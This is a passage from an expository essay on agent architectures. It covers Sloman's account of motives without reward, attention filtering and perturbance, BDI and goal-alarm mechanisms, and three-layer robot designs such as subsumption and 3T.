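The obvious reply is that these motives still depend on reward, but on reward that shaped the motive generators earlier. Natural selection favoured animals whose motive generators helped them survive and reproduce, and an engineer may train a generator by rewarding it for good results. On this view, the robot on the carpet pursues the spoon because of past reward.

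Sloman separates the origin of a mechanism from its operation. Natural selection can explain why animals have a certain motive generator even if the generator represents nothing about survival when it runs. Similarly, a company may have designed a thermostat to make money, but nothing in the thermostat calculates profit.

This answer refutes the claim that motivation *must* involve expecting a reward, because one coherent design without that expectation is a counterexample. Reward may still be relevant to explaining motives, since the history of selection may best explain why an animal has this generator and not another. The answer also doesn't establish how people and animals actually form their motives.

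The separation is less clear when an agent learns throughout its life. Suppose reward adjusts a robot's motive generator every night. During the day, the generator may produce goals without estimating their value, even though reward from the day before helped determine which goals it produces. Sloman's distinction still applies to what the generator computes when it runs, but it no longer matches a division between the distant past and the present.

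Judging programs by what the running mechanism computes also divides reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. Some of these programs estimate the future reward of each available action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Others use reward during training to adjust a network that outputs actions directly, and after training the network need not estimate reward. The second kind is therefore closer to Sloman's robot, although reward shaped everything it does.

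### Is reward enough?

*Reward Is Enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, makes the most ambitious case on the other side. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise the reward an agent gets by acting in its environment. Their example is a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger. To do this well in a complicated world, it needs to recognise good nuts, control its limbs, remember where it buried its food and mislead other squirrels about the location. A single simple aim might therefore account for perception, memory and social skill.

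Silver and colleagues' hypothesis conflicts with Sloman's argument less than the titles suggest. They claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, and Sloman claims that an agent can have a motive without expecting reward. These claims could both be true. If a powerful learner trained on reward developed a motive generator like the robot's, the result would support both Silver and colleagues' account of how to build an agent and Sloman's account of how the finished agent works.

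Research on intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning raises a more specific difficulty for Sloman. Researchers in this field have reproduced play and curiosity, which look like good examples of motivation without reward, by giving the agent an internal reward for such things as novelty or improvement at a task. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010) asked which internal rewards would serve an agent best. In one simulation, an agent lived on a small grid with two boxes, and in one version food appeared in the boxes only during the second half of its life. They measured fitness by how much the agent ate, and tried many reward functions to find those that produced the fittest agents. The best functions rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Agents with these functions practised opening boxes before there was any food, and were good at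 it by the time the food arrived.

This experiment reflects Sloman's distinction between a motive's origin and its operation, since eating determined which reward functions survived while the agent acted on a different reward. But the agent still learned to maximise that internal reward. An observer who saw it opening empty boxes could not tell whether it was seeking an internal reward or pursuing a goal that a generator had produced without any reward. Apparently pointless play therefore does not favour Sloman's account over a reward-based one.

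Later systems have moved closer to his design. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2022) surveys agents that set their own goals and learn to achieve them. Each goal comes with a function that checks whether the agent has achieved it, and the result serves as the reward for learning, so the goal comes before the reward and defines it. Some such agents choose goals at random, much like the robot on the carpet. Others favour goals on which they are making progress, so their choice again depends on an estimate of benefit.

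### Can every choice count as maximising something?

Even if a generator can produce motives without reward, the agent still has to choose among them. *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021) argues that there must be a mechanism to weigh any behaviour against any possible replacement, and that the options compete on prospective reward. On this account, reward governs processes that are neither deliberate nor conscious, and operates even in sleep.

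An agent with one body needs some way to resolve conflicts, but that need does not establish that it chooses by expected reward. The robot resolved its conflict by acting on the most recent desire, and other agents could use a fixed order of priority or a winner-takes-all network. Choosing by expected reward may produce better results than any of these, and there may be good evidence that brains do it.

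A more abstract version of the argument replaces the claim about mechanisms with the claim that an observer can describe whatever an agent does as maximising utility. In its weakest form this is true but uninformative, because the observer can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else, which fits any behaviour, even that of a falling stone.

Describing an agent as maximising utility is more informative if a single utility function has to cover many choices, because the choices must then be consistent. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can fit, since A's utility would have to be greater than itself. Beaudoin and Sloman argued that human motives often lack the required order. One goal may serve a person's concern for health and another the same person's concern for friendship, with no common scale for comparing them. Beaudoin and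 Sloman also held that comparators can use reasons that are not quantities. A committee member who will not tolerate unjustified discrimination may oppose a proposal as soon as he recognises it as discriminatory, and he does not need to store a number for how bad it is.

A critic can answer that the committee member behaves as though discrimination had an enormous negative value. That may be a convenient description, but it doesn't establish what mechanism produces the behaviour. A ball rolling into a valley ends up where its potential energy is low without comparing alternatives. Beaudoin and Sloman were less persuasive when they stated as fact that people's preferences are intransitive, because psychologists still dispute how often this happens once they allow for mistakes and changes of mind.

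*Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith, Källström and colleagues, 2022) raised a related objection to *Reward Is Enough* from within reinforcement learning. It argued that a single reward number is inadequate for agents with several conflicting objectives, and that such agents should receive a separate reward for each, without putting the rewards on a common scale.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) shows that some goals cannot be expressed as a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's current situation and action, not on its history. Suppose a robot may turn left at both of two junctions or right at both, but must not mix the two. If a Markov reward makes "always left" and "always right" equally good and better than any alternative, then left and right must be equally good at each junction. Mixing them is therefore just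 as good, which breaks the rule. The designer can fix this by including the robot's earlier turn in the description of its situation, so the result limits one common form of reward but does not refute reward-based motivation in general.

Evidence from animals does not settle the matter in Sloman's favour either. In *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan described the standard view of motivation as a prediction of total future reward, and judged it incomplete because of experiments that Dickinson and Balleine had reviewed. In many cases an animal is deciding whether a single response is worth making, rather than choosing among several actions. This calls for a more complicated theory of reward, but does not require abandoning reward. A stronger test would look for a motive that persists after the animal has learned that nothing good comes of it, though a critic could still propose an internal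 reward like the one for opening empty boxes. Researchers can check for such a reward in a robot by reading its program, but in an animal they have to infer it from behaviour and brain measurements.

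## How does a layered agent decide which motives to attend to?

Motive generators can produce motives faster than the agent can think about them, so in the Birmingham designs a new motive has to pass an attention filter before the agent deliberates about it. The agent then makes further decisions about each motive that gets through, and it will never act on many of those motives.

### The life of a motive

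Suppose a nanny in the robot nursery detects that a baby's battery is low. A generator produces a motive to recharge the baby, and a fast mechanism gives that motive a level of insistence. The filter compares this level with its current threshold. A motive below the threshold stays out of deliberation, but it may get through later if the threshold drops or the generator reactivates it with greater insistence.

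*Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) describes a motive that gets through as having "surfaced". The nursemaid can now assess it by working out how much it matters, how soon she would have to act and what the downsides of acting would be. She may adopt the motive as an intention, reject it or put it off. If she adopts it, she has to decide when to plan for it and how to order the resulting actions among everything else she means to do. Beaudoin and Sloman call this ordering of actions "metaplanning".

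Beaudoin and Sloman wanted the nursemaid to plan with "anytime algorithms", which can stop at any moment with a usable answer and give a better one the longer they run. If a baby is about to fall into a ditch, the nursemaid needs only enough of a plan to start a nanny moving.

She continues to monitor the nursery while she plans and while the nannies act. If the baby moves away from the ditch by itself, she should drop the motive. If something more pressing comes up, she may suspend the plan and save it so that she does not have to start again. Resuming it later is sometimes a mistake, because its assumptions may no longer hold. She also needs a record of what she has decided about each motive, since several nannies may report the same baby, and a motive she rejected an hour ago may need to be reconsidered.

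These steps have no fixed order. The nursemaid may assess a motive after adopting it, and a very insistent motive may go straight to the planner without any assessment.

### Importance, urgency, cost, intensity and insistence

A motive's importance is how much satisfying it matters to the agent. Urgency concerns time, and Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish two kinds. Terminal urgency is the time left before it is too late to satisfy the motive. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching the five o'clock train has a terminal urgency of fifteen minutes. Gradual urgency is how losses or benefits change with delay, as when a student loses five points for each day that a paper is late.

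Urgency does not always rise steadily. A gardener who misses the season for sowing has no reason to hurry until the next one approaches. Delay can also change how likely an outcome is rather than how large it is. For example, the longer a bicycle stands unlocked, the more likely someone is to steal it.

The cost of a motive includes the thinking time it takes as well as the physical resources. An opportunity is a situation that lowers this cost. Beaudoin and Sloman point out that Prolog, a logic programming language, cannot take cost into account unless a programmer adds further control. It works through its goals in the order it finds them and cannot skip one for being too hard to prove.

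Intensity is the strength with which a motive drives behaviour, and insistence is its tendency to capture attention. (The 1991 proposal uses "intensity" for something else, the strength of a nanny's signal, which determines the insistence of the resulting motive.)

A motive can be high on one of these measures and low on another. Making a will is important, but for most healthy people it has little urgency and rarely comes to mind. Buying half-price biscuits before the offer ends in ten minutes is urgent but trivial. When someone walks to work deep in conversation, the goal of getting there controls every step but takes almost no attention, so its intensity is high and its insistence is low. Beaudoin and colleagues give the opposite example of an earworm, a tune that someone cannot get out of their head, which may be insistent without having any importance, urgency or intensity.

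Insistence is meant to reflect importance and urgency, so the earworm's high insistence is an error. Some such errors are unavoidable, because accurately estimating a motive's importance would require deliberation, and the filter exists so that deliberation doesn't have to consider every motive. The mechanism that assigns insistence therefore has to use signs that take little processing to detect, such as a loud noise or a low reading.

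### Why one score is not enough

Beaudoin and Sloman denied that an agent can always combine all these measures into one score for each motive and work down the list. Part of their argument, discussed earlier in connection with reward, rests on motives that serve unrelated concerns such as health and friendship. They also argued that much of what an agent learns by assessing a motive consists of facts rather than amounts. For instance, when it considers what will go wrong if it waits, it may discover that a baby will be out of any nanny's reach. A score could record how bad that would be, but the planner also needs a description of the problem. Similarly, an agent that decides to "do X unless Y" has to store Y.

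Their alternative is a partial ordering, in which only some pairs of motives have a definite order. The nursemaid might rank both "save the baby at the ditch" and "recharge the dying baby" above "send the oldest baby home" without ranking the first two against each other. The ordering may also change with context.

If she has only one nanny free, she can simply help whichever of the two babies she heard about first.

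The attention filter, as described so far, puts every motive on one numerical scale. This is consistent with Beaudoin and Sloman's argument, which concerns considered assessment, because they treat insistence as a separate and cruder rule of thumb. Beaudoin and colleagues regard even this single number as a simplification. The filter could have different rules for different things, so that any threat to a parent's own child gets through, whatever else the parent is doing. The agent also might not store insistence explicitly.

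### The nursemaid and her reports

The nursery in the 1991 proposal is a set of play areas with gates between them and ditches around the outside. The nannies can see through the fences but not through the walls, so the nursemaid's picture of the nursery is always incomplete. Each report to her has an intensity, a sender and a description of the problem. Simple rules set the intensity, which rises as a baby gets closer to a ditch or as a low battery loses charge. It is always high for a dead robot, because a dead robot makes nearby babies more likely to fall ill.

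Some problems are not visible to any nanny. For example, the nursemaid has to use the absence of reports about a baby to infer that it is missing. She then sends herself a signal whose intensity depends on the baby's age and how long ago she last had news of it.

Beaudoin and Sloman describe an episode in which an agent learns that one area is overcrowded and that a baby has a low battery. She first has a nanny move a baby next door to relieve the crowding. She has just started on the battery when she infers that an old baby has disappeared, so she stops to ask every nanny for a view of its area. While she waits for the answers, she returns to the battery and has the baby taken to the recharge point. That would overcrowd the recharging area, so she has another baby moved out. Throughout, she ignores a third baby whose charge is also low.

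The nursemaid can save some thinking by leaving details to the nannies, for example by telling one to pick up whichever baby is nearest a gate. But a nanny knows less than she does and may carry the baby through a crowded area where others will hit it. Beaudoin and Sloman thought this risk was sometimes worth taking, since the nursemaid often has no time to find the best solution.

Beaudoin's design for the nursemaid became known as NML1. He was still implementing it in 1991, and the episode above is a specification of how it should behave rather than a record of a run. A later program provides firmer evidence that such an architecture can run. *MINDER1* (Wright and Sloman, 1997) describes an agent that operated in a simulated, changing world and partially realised the same approach to motives and attention. NML1 is therefore useful mainly as a detailed statement of what such an agent has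 to do.

### A worked example of the filter

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The threshold starts at 5. A nanny reports that baby A is close to a ditch, and the motive to move it has an insistence of 8, so it passes the threshold. The nearest nanny is already carrying another baby, which makes the rescue awkward, and the threshold rises to 7 to protect the nursemaid's thinking.

Baby B now has 40% of its charge left and is losing five percentage points a minute. The rule for low batteries starts from 8 and subtracts 1 for every ten percentage points of charge left, which gives an insistence of 4. The agent attends only to motives whose insistence is above the threshold.

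| Minute | Motive | Insistence | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Move baby A from the ditch | 8 | 5 | Gets through, and the threshold rises |
| 0 | Recharge baby B (40% charge) | 4 | 7 | Blocked |
| 5 | Recharge baby B (15% charge) | 6.5 | 7 | Blocked |
| 7 | Recharge baby B (5% charge) | 7.5 | 7 | Gets through |

Baby B's battery will be empty at minute 8. If the recharge point is half a minute away, the filter has worked well, because the nursemaid had seven minutes to concentrate on the ditch and can still save baby B. If the journey takes three minutes, baby B had to set off by minute 5, when the filter was still blocking the motive to recharge it.

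The rule fails because it uses the charge and ignores the distance. A designer could add the distance, but the mechanism would then have to estimate a route for every low battery, which is the sort of work it was supposed to leave to deliberation. A threshold of 6 would have let the motive through at minute 5, but also every other motive between 6 and 7. Beaudoin and colleagues conclude that no design for insistence and filtering can be perfect, because each correction has a drawback of this kind.

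### When a postponed motive keeps coming back

Suppose baby C is missing. The nursemaid has asked every nanny to look for it and decided that nothing more needs doing for ten minutes. However, the signal for a missing baby grows stronger with time, so a minute later the motive passes the filter again. She takes twenty seconds to recall her decision and postpone the motive again. This repeats every minute, so she spends a third of her thinking time on a question she has already settled, and three such motives would leave her no time to think about anything else.

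Beaudoin named this state "perturbance" in his 1994 thesis. In this state, insistent motives tend to disrupt or influence the agent's deliberation even if the agent tries to prevent this through meta-management. Because perturbance is a tendency, an agent can be in this state before it tries to concentrate on something else, just as a glass can be fragile before anyone drops it.

Sloman and Croucher had called this state "emotion" before Beaudoin named it "perturbance". He wanted a technical term so that researchers could study the state without arguing about what "emotion" ought to mean. Sloman later renamed it "tertiary emotion", and in 2020 Beaudoin and colleagues went back to "perturbance".

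Sloman and Croucher compared perturbance to thrashing in a computer's operating system. A machine with too many tasks and too little memory can spend most of its time switching between tasks and get little done. Thrashing is an unintended effect of how the system works, and perturbance is likewise a side effect of generators, insistence rules and a filter that are all there for good reasons.

Letting the nursemaid silence a motive once she has postponed it works only if the motive can wait. Otherwise, she loses the signal that would have corrected her. Some separation between the agent's decisions and the insistence of its motives is therefore useful, though this doesn't settle how much. *Perturbance*, by Beaudoin, Hyniewska and Hudlicka, lists among its open problems how an agent manages insistence.

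Perturbance also covers more than Simon's interrupts. Beaudoin and colleagues allow for a motive that takes up some of the agent's capacity while the agent keeps thinking about something else. The agent may then think more slowly or more concretely, without stopping that train of thought.

### Grief as perturbance

*Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin, 1996) uses this machinery to interpret people's reports of grief. In this account, someone who loves another person has an "attachment structure", which includes motives concerning that person, generators that produce more of them, and rules that make them highly insistent. The structure remains after that person dies. For example, a widow may see her husband's favourite cheese in a shop and form the motive to buy it for him, because the generator responds to the cheese and contains no record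 of his death.

Grief, on this view, is a long reorganisation in which the mourner dismantles the structure. It takes over so much of her thinking because the structure produces many insistent motives and her capacity to consider them is small. Grief also partly prolongs itself, because to detach herself the mourner has to think a great deal about the person she has lost, which can keep the perturbance going.

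The account explains why deciding to think about something else often fails, and why grief can last for months even though many psychological theories treat emotions as lasting a few hours at most. Beaudoin and colleagues later applied the same idea to infatuation, in which an attachment structure is growing rather than breaking down, and thoughts of one person intrude similarly.

Wright and colleagues called their architecture an early stage in the search for a better one, and did not claim that it is part of the causal structure of the human mind. They interpreted cases that people had already described. Their interpretation would carry more weight if it predicted something surprising, such as which mourners will have the most intrusive thoughts. A natural prediction is that mourners who move away from familiar surroundings will have fewer intrusive thoughts, because fewer things would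 trigger the old generators. But we would expect that from common sense too, so confirming it would not do much to support this architecture over others.

Wright and Sloman report that perturbance can emerge in their program, MINDER1, from interactions between its components, so an agent does not need a dedicated emotion component to get into this state. This makes the explanation of intrusive thoughts coherent and shows that part of it can run on a computer. It does not show whether human grief arises in the same way, or whether a program in this state feels anything.

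### Is a disturbance of attention enough for emotion?

The psychologists Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, mainly objected that perturbance explains too little if it is only a disturbance of attention. Someone who cannot stop thinking about a crossword has lost some control of attention, but nobody would say that they were grieving. Castelfranchi and Miceli still admired much of the work, including its attention to how grief intrudes and to people's wish to control their own emotional state. They considered the architecture more psychologically interesting than rival agent designs of the time, though less formalised and less fully implemented.

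In *Response to the Commentaries*, Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996) agreed that "information processing" in one familiar sense could not support their explanation. They meant the kind of processing found in software that controls an aircraft, where the internal states make things happen. They claimed that in a suitable architecture, such states could have all the causal powers needed for pain and pleasure. They acknowledged that this was not obvious and left its defence for another occasion.

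The reply answers part of the objection by showing that an information-processing theory can include motives and their effects, but it doesn't explain what distinguishes grief from the crossword. In the 1996 account, perturbance in grief has a negative character and comes from an attachment structure, which gives some basis for the distinction. But Castelfranchi and Miceli wanted the theory to explain that negative character, and the mechanism of perturbance doesn't explain it.

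Castelfranchi and Miceli also complained that the analysis reduced grief to a need for cognitive reorganisation and neglected other functions grief might have in a person's emotional life. This criticism is fair if the paper is a theory of grief, but has less force if grief is an example used to illustrate a way of studying minds, which is how Wright and colleagues presented it.

A third commentator, the philosopher Dan Lloyd, gave a personal example in *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*. While working on his response, he watched his one-year-old daughter open and close a cabinet door. He thought how terrible it would be to lose someone he loved, felt a pang of love for her, and stopped thinking about the paper. Lloyd called these feelings perturbances, but by the definition above they would qualify only if they tended to return when he tried to get back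 to work. He added that people who are suffering may suffer more when they discover that they can do nothing about the cause. Wright and colleagues accepted that their architecture would have to accommodate this.

### Emotion as a control mechanism

Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck of IBM disputed Sloman's claim that emotion is an emergent state and so need not be a component of the architecture. In *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (2002), they argued that an agent needs an emotion mechanism to coordinate its layers, respond flexibly to new situations and learn new goals. Without one, they said, a designer would have to foresee each conflict between processes and specify a response to it.

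Their proposed mechanism has two main dimensions. Arousal controls how narrowly the agent concentrates, and valence marks a state or experience as good or bad for the agent's goals. They supported the idea with evidence that emotion affects people's memory, perception and attention. They cited research in which positive feelings improved problem-solving and learning, and argued that neither alarms nor conflicts over resources explain this well. They also questioned Sloman's suggestion that some emotions involve no bodily change, since guilt, one of his examples, goes with measurable stress responses.

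This evidence is a problem for the view that emotion consists only of perturbance. It is less of a problem for Sloman, who also recognised emotions that arise from reactive alarms and from deliberation. Alvarado and colleagues also took him to mean that emotion has no direct causal role in behaviour because it is a by-product. But a by-product can have large effects, as when thrashing brings a computer almost to a halt. In their 2020 paper, Beaudoin and colleagues similarly say that perturbance has no function of its own but matters a great deal, because whatever influences deliberation influences the agent.

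Some of the disagreement is about what to call "emotion". Strong arousal narrows attention in the IBM design, and a higher filter threshold does much the same in Sloman's. Alvarado and colleagues count this as part of emotion, while Sloman treats the filter as an ordinary mechanism that any busy agent needs. The designs differ more substantially over valence, which gives the whole IBM system a common way to mark things as good or bad, whereas Beaudoin and Sloman doubted that the agent's concerns could share a scale. MINDER1 does not settle which design is better, because producing perturbance without an emotion component does not show that the agent would do as well without one as with one.

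### Filtering by existing plans

Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack (1988) approached the same shortage of thinking time differently in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. Their early belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture keeps separate records of what the agent believes, what it wants and what it has decided to do. The agent uses its existing plans to filter new options. If an option is incompatible with something the agent already intends, the agent normally discards it without deliberation.

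Suppose that the hospital robot intends to deliver a parcel to the fourth floor by noon. The robot considers a request to collect a sample from the same floor because it fits this plan, but the filter blocks a request to be in the basement at five to twelve. A second mechanism, the filter override, detects options that may deserve attention even though they conflict with the plan. A report of a fire on the third floor might trigger it. If the override is too sensitive, the robot will keep reconsidering its plan, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the robot will continue the delivery despite the fire.

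Sloman's filter tests how insistent a motive is, while Bratman, Israel and Pollack's tests whether an option fits the agent's plans. Polishing a door handle on the way to the fourth floor would pass the plan-based filter, provided there was time, because it doesn't conflict with the agent's plans, but Sloman's filter would probably block it. Sloman's filter would also let through an insistent motive that was incompatible with the current plan, and deliberation would then have to resolve the conflict.

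The two filters also need different information. A filter based on insistence only compares a motive's insistence with a threshold. Checking an option against a set of plans takes some reasoning about times and places, so designers have to keep the check fast or it will use up the time it was meant to save. An agent could well use both filters. The filter override already resembles a threshold on insistence, and if it kept firing for an option the agent had just rejected, the agent would be in a state much like perturbance.

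Later BDI research still treats commitment to a plan as something the agent must review. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014) hold in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* that an agent in an unpredictable environment must regularly evaluate whether its current goals are the best ones to pursue. Leask describes in *GROVE* how BDI agents revise their intentions to keep them consistent with each other and with the agents' beliefs, and adds that a rational agent must also consider how good the revised intentions are.

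### Norman and Long's goal alarms

Reviewing a goal takes time, so an agent needs a way to decide when to do it. In *Alarms*, Norman and Long proposed a heuristic for this and tested it on a simulated warehouse agent. Their "alarm" is like an alarm clock for a single goal, and when it goes off, the agent only considers that goal. Sloman uses the same word for a mechanism that redirects much of the system at once.

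To set an alarm, the agent estimates the goal's deadline, how long the work will take, and the earliest time it would make sense to start. The alarm's intensity rises in a straight line from that earliest time and peaks at the last moment when the agent could start and still finish by the deadline. The height of the peak depends on the goal's importance.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer will collect an order of frozen food at 5 pm. Preparing it takes an hour, and food prepared before 2 pm would spoil. The intensity is therefore zero until 2 pm, then rises linearly to a peak of 8 at 4 pm, so t minutes after 2 pm it is 8t/120. With the threshold at 5, the agent first considers the order at 3:15. If the agent is busier and the threshold is 7, it waits until 3:45. If the threshold is above 8, it does not consider the order at all, however close the deadline.

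The alarm's intensity also rises temporarily when something threatens the goal or gives the agent a chance to satisfy it easily. Commitments to other work shift the whole curve earlier. If the threshold is 5 and the agent has already committed half an hour to other work, it would consider the order at 2:45 instead of 3:15. When the agent adopts a goal, the intensity falls and then gradually recovers, so the same mechanism later prompts the agent to review its decision.

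Norman and Long report a run over 50 time units with two goals, to satisfy a customer's order and to restock the warehouse. The customer arrived early, at time 20. The agent treated this as a danger to the order goal, whose intensity jumped above the threshold, and it adopted the goal. The threshold then rose because the agent was busy, and the restocking alarm stayed below it even at its peak, at about time 35. The agent finished the order at time 38, and the threshold began to fall. Around time 40 the order alarm went off again, but the agent found that it had already satisfied that goal and deleted the alarm. It did not consider restocking until time 50.

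The run shows that the mechanism works as its designers intended in a situation they constructed. Norman and Long did not compare the agent with one that had no alarms, or with one that dealt with its goals in order of deadline, so it is unclear how much the alarms helped, how much thinking the agent saved, or how often waiting would have caused it problems.

Norman's doctoral thesis, *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (1997), describes a longer simulation and lists the state of the alarms at 27 points between 6 a.m. on a Monday and 5 a.m. the next day. The threshold starts at 5, reaches 7.5 at 11 a.m. and falls to 2.5 by 4 a.m. A goal with a constant intensity of 4 would therefore not get the agent's attention until 9 p.m., when the threshold falls to 4.

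Norman and Long's agent does some of its reasoning earlier than Sloman's would. When an event might call for a new goal, the agent first decides whether to create one and estimates its deadline, duration and importance. The alarm starts to control the agent's attention only after that. Norman and Long say that generating goals this way takes a lot of computation, and they reduce it by having recurring goals, such as restocking every Thursday, return automatically. For an order due this afternoon, a careful estimate at the start is probably worthwhile, because the agent can then leave the order alone until its alarm goes off. When a baby is at the edge of a ditch, the nursemaid has no time for such an estimate and has to rely on a cruder measure that is available at once.

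## Do three-layer robots have the same three layers?

Robot builders of the 1990s also settled on three layers, and they too called the bottom one reactive and the top one deliberative. But their middle layer does a different job from meta-management. Erann Gat of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had designed one of these architectures. His paper *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) explains how robotics arrived at them, starting with the failure of a simpler design.

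### Brooks's case against central planning

Until about 1985, most AI researchers divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and acting. The sensing system built a model of the world, the planner used it and a goal to produce a plan, and the execution system carried out the plan. Information moved only in that direction. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. If one step had an unexpected result, the robot went on to the next step anyway, perhaps in the wrong place. Gat calls this "running researcher syndrome", in which someone has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop button.

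Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed a different design, the subsumption architecture, in 1986. He argued that a general planner or vision system is inherently inefficient because it has to be powerful enough for every task the robot might face. He instead divided the control system by task, with no central planner and no plans. Each "behaviour" connects sensors to motors for a single job, such as avoiding obstacles, and consists of small finite state machines (devices that switch among a fixed set of states) joined by wires. A higher behaviour takes control by replacing the signal on a lower behaviour's wire.

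Subsumption robots moved quickly around laboratories while robots that planned were still computing their next actions. The most ambitious, Herbert, searched offices for drinks cans and brought them back. But Herbert was unreliable, and Gat found no record of it completing the whole task without a mistake.

He also quotes a 1991 critique by Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried the architecture. Upper behaviours interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to a lower behaviour could force them to redesign the whole controller. They also found that a lower behaviour should sometimes override a higher one, which the architecture doesn't provide for. Brooks had suggested that behaviours could communicate through their effects on the world, but very similar states of the world can mean different things in different contexts. A hospital robot at a ward door,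 for example, may be arriving with a parcel or leaving without one.

Two small robots, Tooth and Rocky III, avoided some of these problems. Their higher layers gave advice to the lower layers instead of replacing the lower layers' signals. Tooth, completed in 1989, had two processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for foam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Both robots ran dozens of trials without failing. But giving either robot a new task required rewriting its program, because the task existed only in the program's structure.

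### The controller, the sequencer and the deliberator

At least three groups, working more or less independently, solved that problem in a similar way. They kept the fast reactive mechanisms, brought back a planner, and put a third component between the two. Gat calls the three components the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator.

The controller runs feedback loops that connect sensors to motors, such as one for following a wall at a fixed distance. The sequencer chooses which loops run and switches between them as the task proceeds. The deliberator handles slow computation, usually planning. All three run at the same time, and the robot may switch behaviours several times before the deliberator produces a result.

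Gat thought there was a good reason to have exactly three components. Stored information can go out of date, but a robot that stores nothing depends entirely on its sensors. Sonar, for instance, can miss a smooth wall when the sound bounces away at an angle, and a robot with no memory will then behave as though the wall had vanished. Gat therefore sorted algorithms by the information they store. Those that store nothing belong in the controller, those that remember the past belong in the sequencer, and those that predict the future belong in the deliberator.

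He does allow the controller to keep information for a short, fixed time, so that any error the information causes will soon end. The controller should also detect its own failures so that the sequencer can try something else. The sequencer may keep long records but should not search through possible futures, since that could take too long to keep up with changes in the environment.

Gat drew these rules from the algorithms that had worked on real robots in their environments, not from a theory of mind. If the world changed slowly enough, or if planners were fast enough, a designer could put a planner in the controller. The boundaries between layers therefore depend on how fast the hardware runs and how fast the environment changes, and they could move as computers improve.

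### How 3T carries out a task

The 3T architecture, named for its three tiers, shows how the components work together. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues illustrate it with a repair robot on a space station in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (1997). A human supervisor assigns the robot several sites to inspect or repair. The planner combines these jobs with routine maintenance in a partly ordered plan, whose first task might be to go to a particular camera site.

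The sequencer has a library of "reactive action packages" (RAPs), each describing how to do one routine task in various circumstances. To attach the robot to a spacecraft, for example, a RAP uses a magnet if the hull contains iron and a gripper if it doesn't. For the journey to the camera site, the planner selects a RAP for navigation. The sequencer breaks this RAP down into simpler ones and switches on the necessary skills in the bottom tier, along with a monitor that checks whether the docking arm is close enough to the site. When the monitor reports success, the RAP ends and the planner starts the next task.

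Each tier handles a different kind of failure. If the robot's right arm breaks, the sequencer substitutes the left, and the planner then changes the arm assigned to later tasks. If an attachment point fails, the sequencer picks another from a list. If the planner finds that the new point is also convenient for the next repair, it leaves out a journey. After enough faults, it abandons the whole plan and sends the robot back to its dock.

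Bonasso and colleagues also explain how they decide which layer a new piece of software belongs in. Anything that must run in a tight loop, such as obstacle avoidance, has to be a skill. Path planning must not be a skill, because other skills would have to wait for its answer. Work that needs a lot of data, such as processing a camera image, also belongs among the skills, which then send the sequencer only a short message. If a RAP begins to look ahead or allocate resources, they move that work to the planner. None of these rules concerns whether the robot can examine its own thinking.

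### Where the two schemes differ

The table sets the robot layers beside the rows of the CogAff grid.

| Robot layer | What it does | Information it stores | Cycle time in 3T | Nearest CogAff row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Runs feedback loops | None, or only briefly | Milliseconds | Reactive |
| Sequencer | Selects and orders behaviours | Memory of the past | Tenths of a second | Reactive |
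| Deliberator | Plans | Predictions of the future | Seconds to tens of seconds | Deliberative |
| No standard layer | Monitors and redirects the agent's own thinking | Records of past thinking | None given | Meta-management |

The sequencer belongs in the reactive row because it chooses among ready-made methods without comparing what would happen if it tried each one. It is much more capable than a reflex because a RAP has an explicit condition for success, so the goal of being at the camera site lasts until the robot gets there or gives up. But deliberation, by Sloman's definition, requires constructing and comparing multi-step possibilities, and the sequencer leaves that to the planner.

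Three-layer robots therefore split one of Sloman's rows into two layers and usually have nothing in his top row, meta-management. Gat also sorts mechanisms by whether their stored information is about the past or the future, whereas meta-management depends on whether the information is about the agent's own processes. A record of failed plans is a memory of the past, so Gat's criterion would put it in the sequencer. But working out from that record why planning keeps failing could take as long as planning itself, which would put the same job in the deliberator.

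Without the top row, a 3T robot could get stuck like the hospital robot at the locked door. It would detect each failure to get through, but its planner could produce the same route again unless someone had arranged for the failure to change the map.

Some robot architectures control their own deliberation to a degree. In 3T, the planner normally sends plans to the sequencer, but in ATLANTIS, Gat's architecture, the sequencer decides when to call the planner, though this needs no judgement about whether the planning is going well. Barbara Hayes-Roth's Guardian, a program for monitoring patients in intensive care, comes closer to meta-management. As Bonasso and colleagues describe it, Guardian's deliberative component can adjust its own performance and that of the faster component below it. They chose not to give 3T this ability. Its deliberative and reactive control both run all the time,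 and the robot doesn't reason about which to use.

The schemes also differ in where goals come from. Sloman wanted motive generators that run alongside the planner. In the 3T space-station example, people supply the main tasks, and the robot derives further goals from them. That suits a maintenance robot, whose owners want it to do the work they assign. But the robot's skill at pursuing goals is no evidence that it can produce top-level motives.

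### A third layer that models agents

In *TouringMachines* (1992), Innes Ferguson designed a three-layer architecture that looks more like Sloman's. Its agents had to navigate a simulated world, meet deadlines and cope with other agents. The reactive layer deals with immediate threats, and the planning layer works out how to complete the agent's tasks. The modelling layer explains and predicts how agents behave, and uses the results to find conflicts between goals before they cause trouble.

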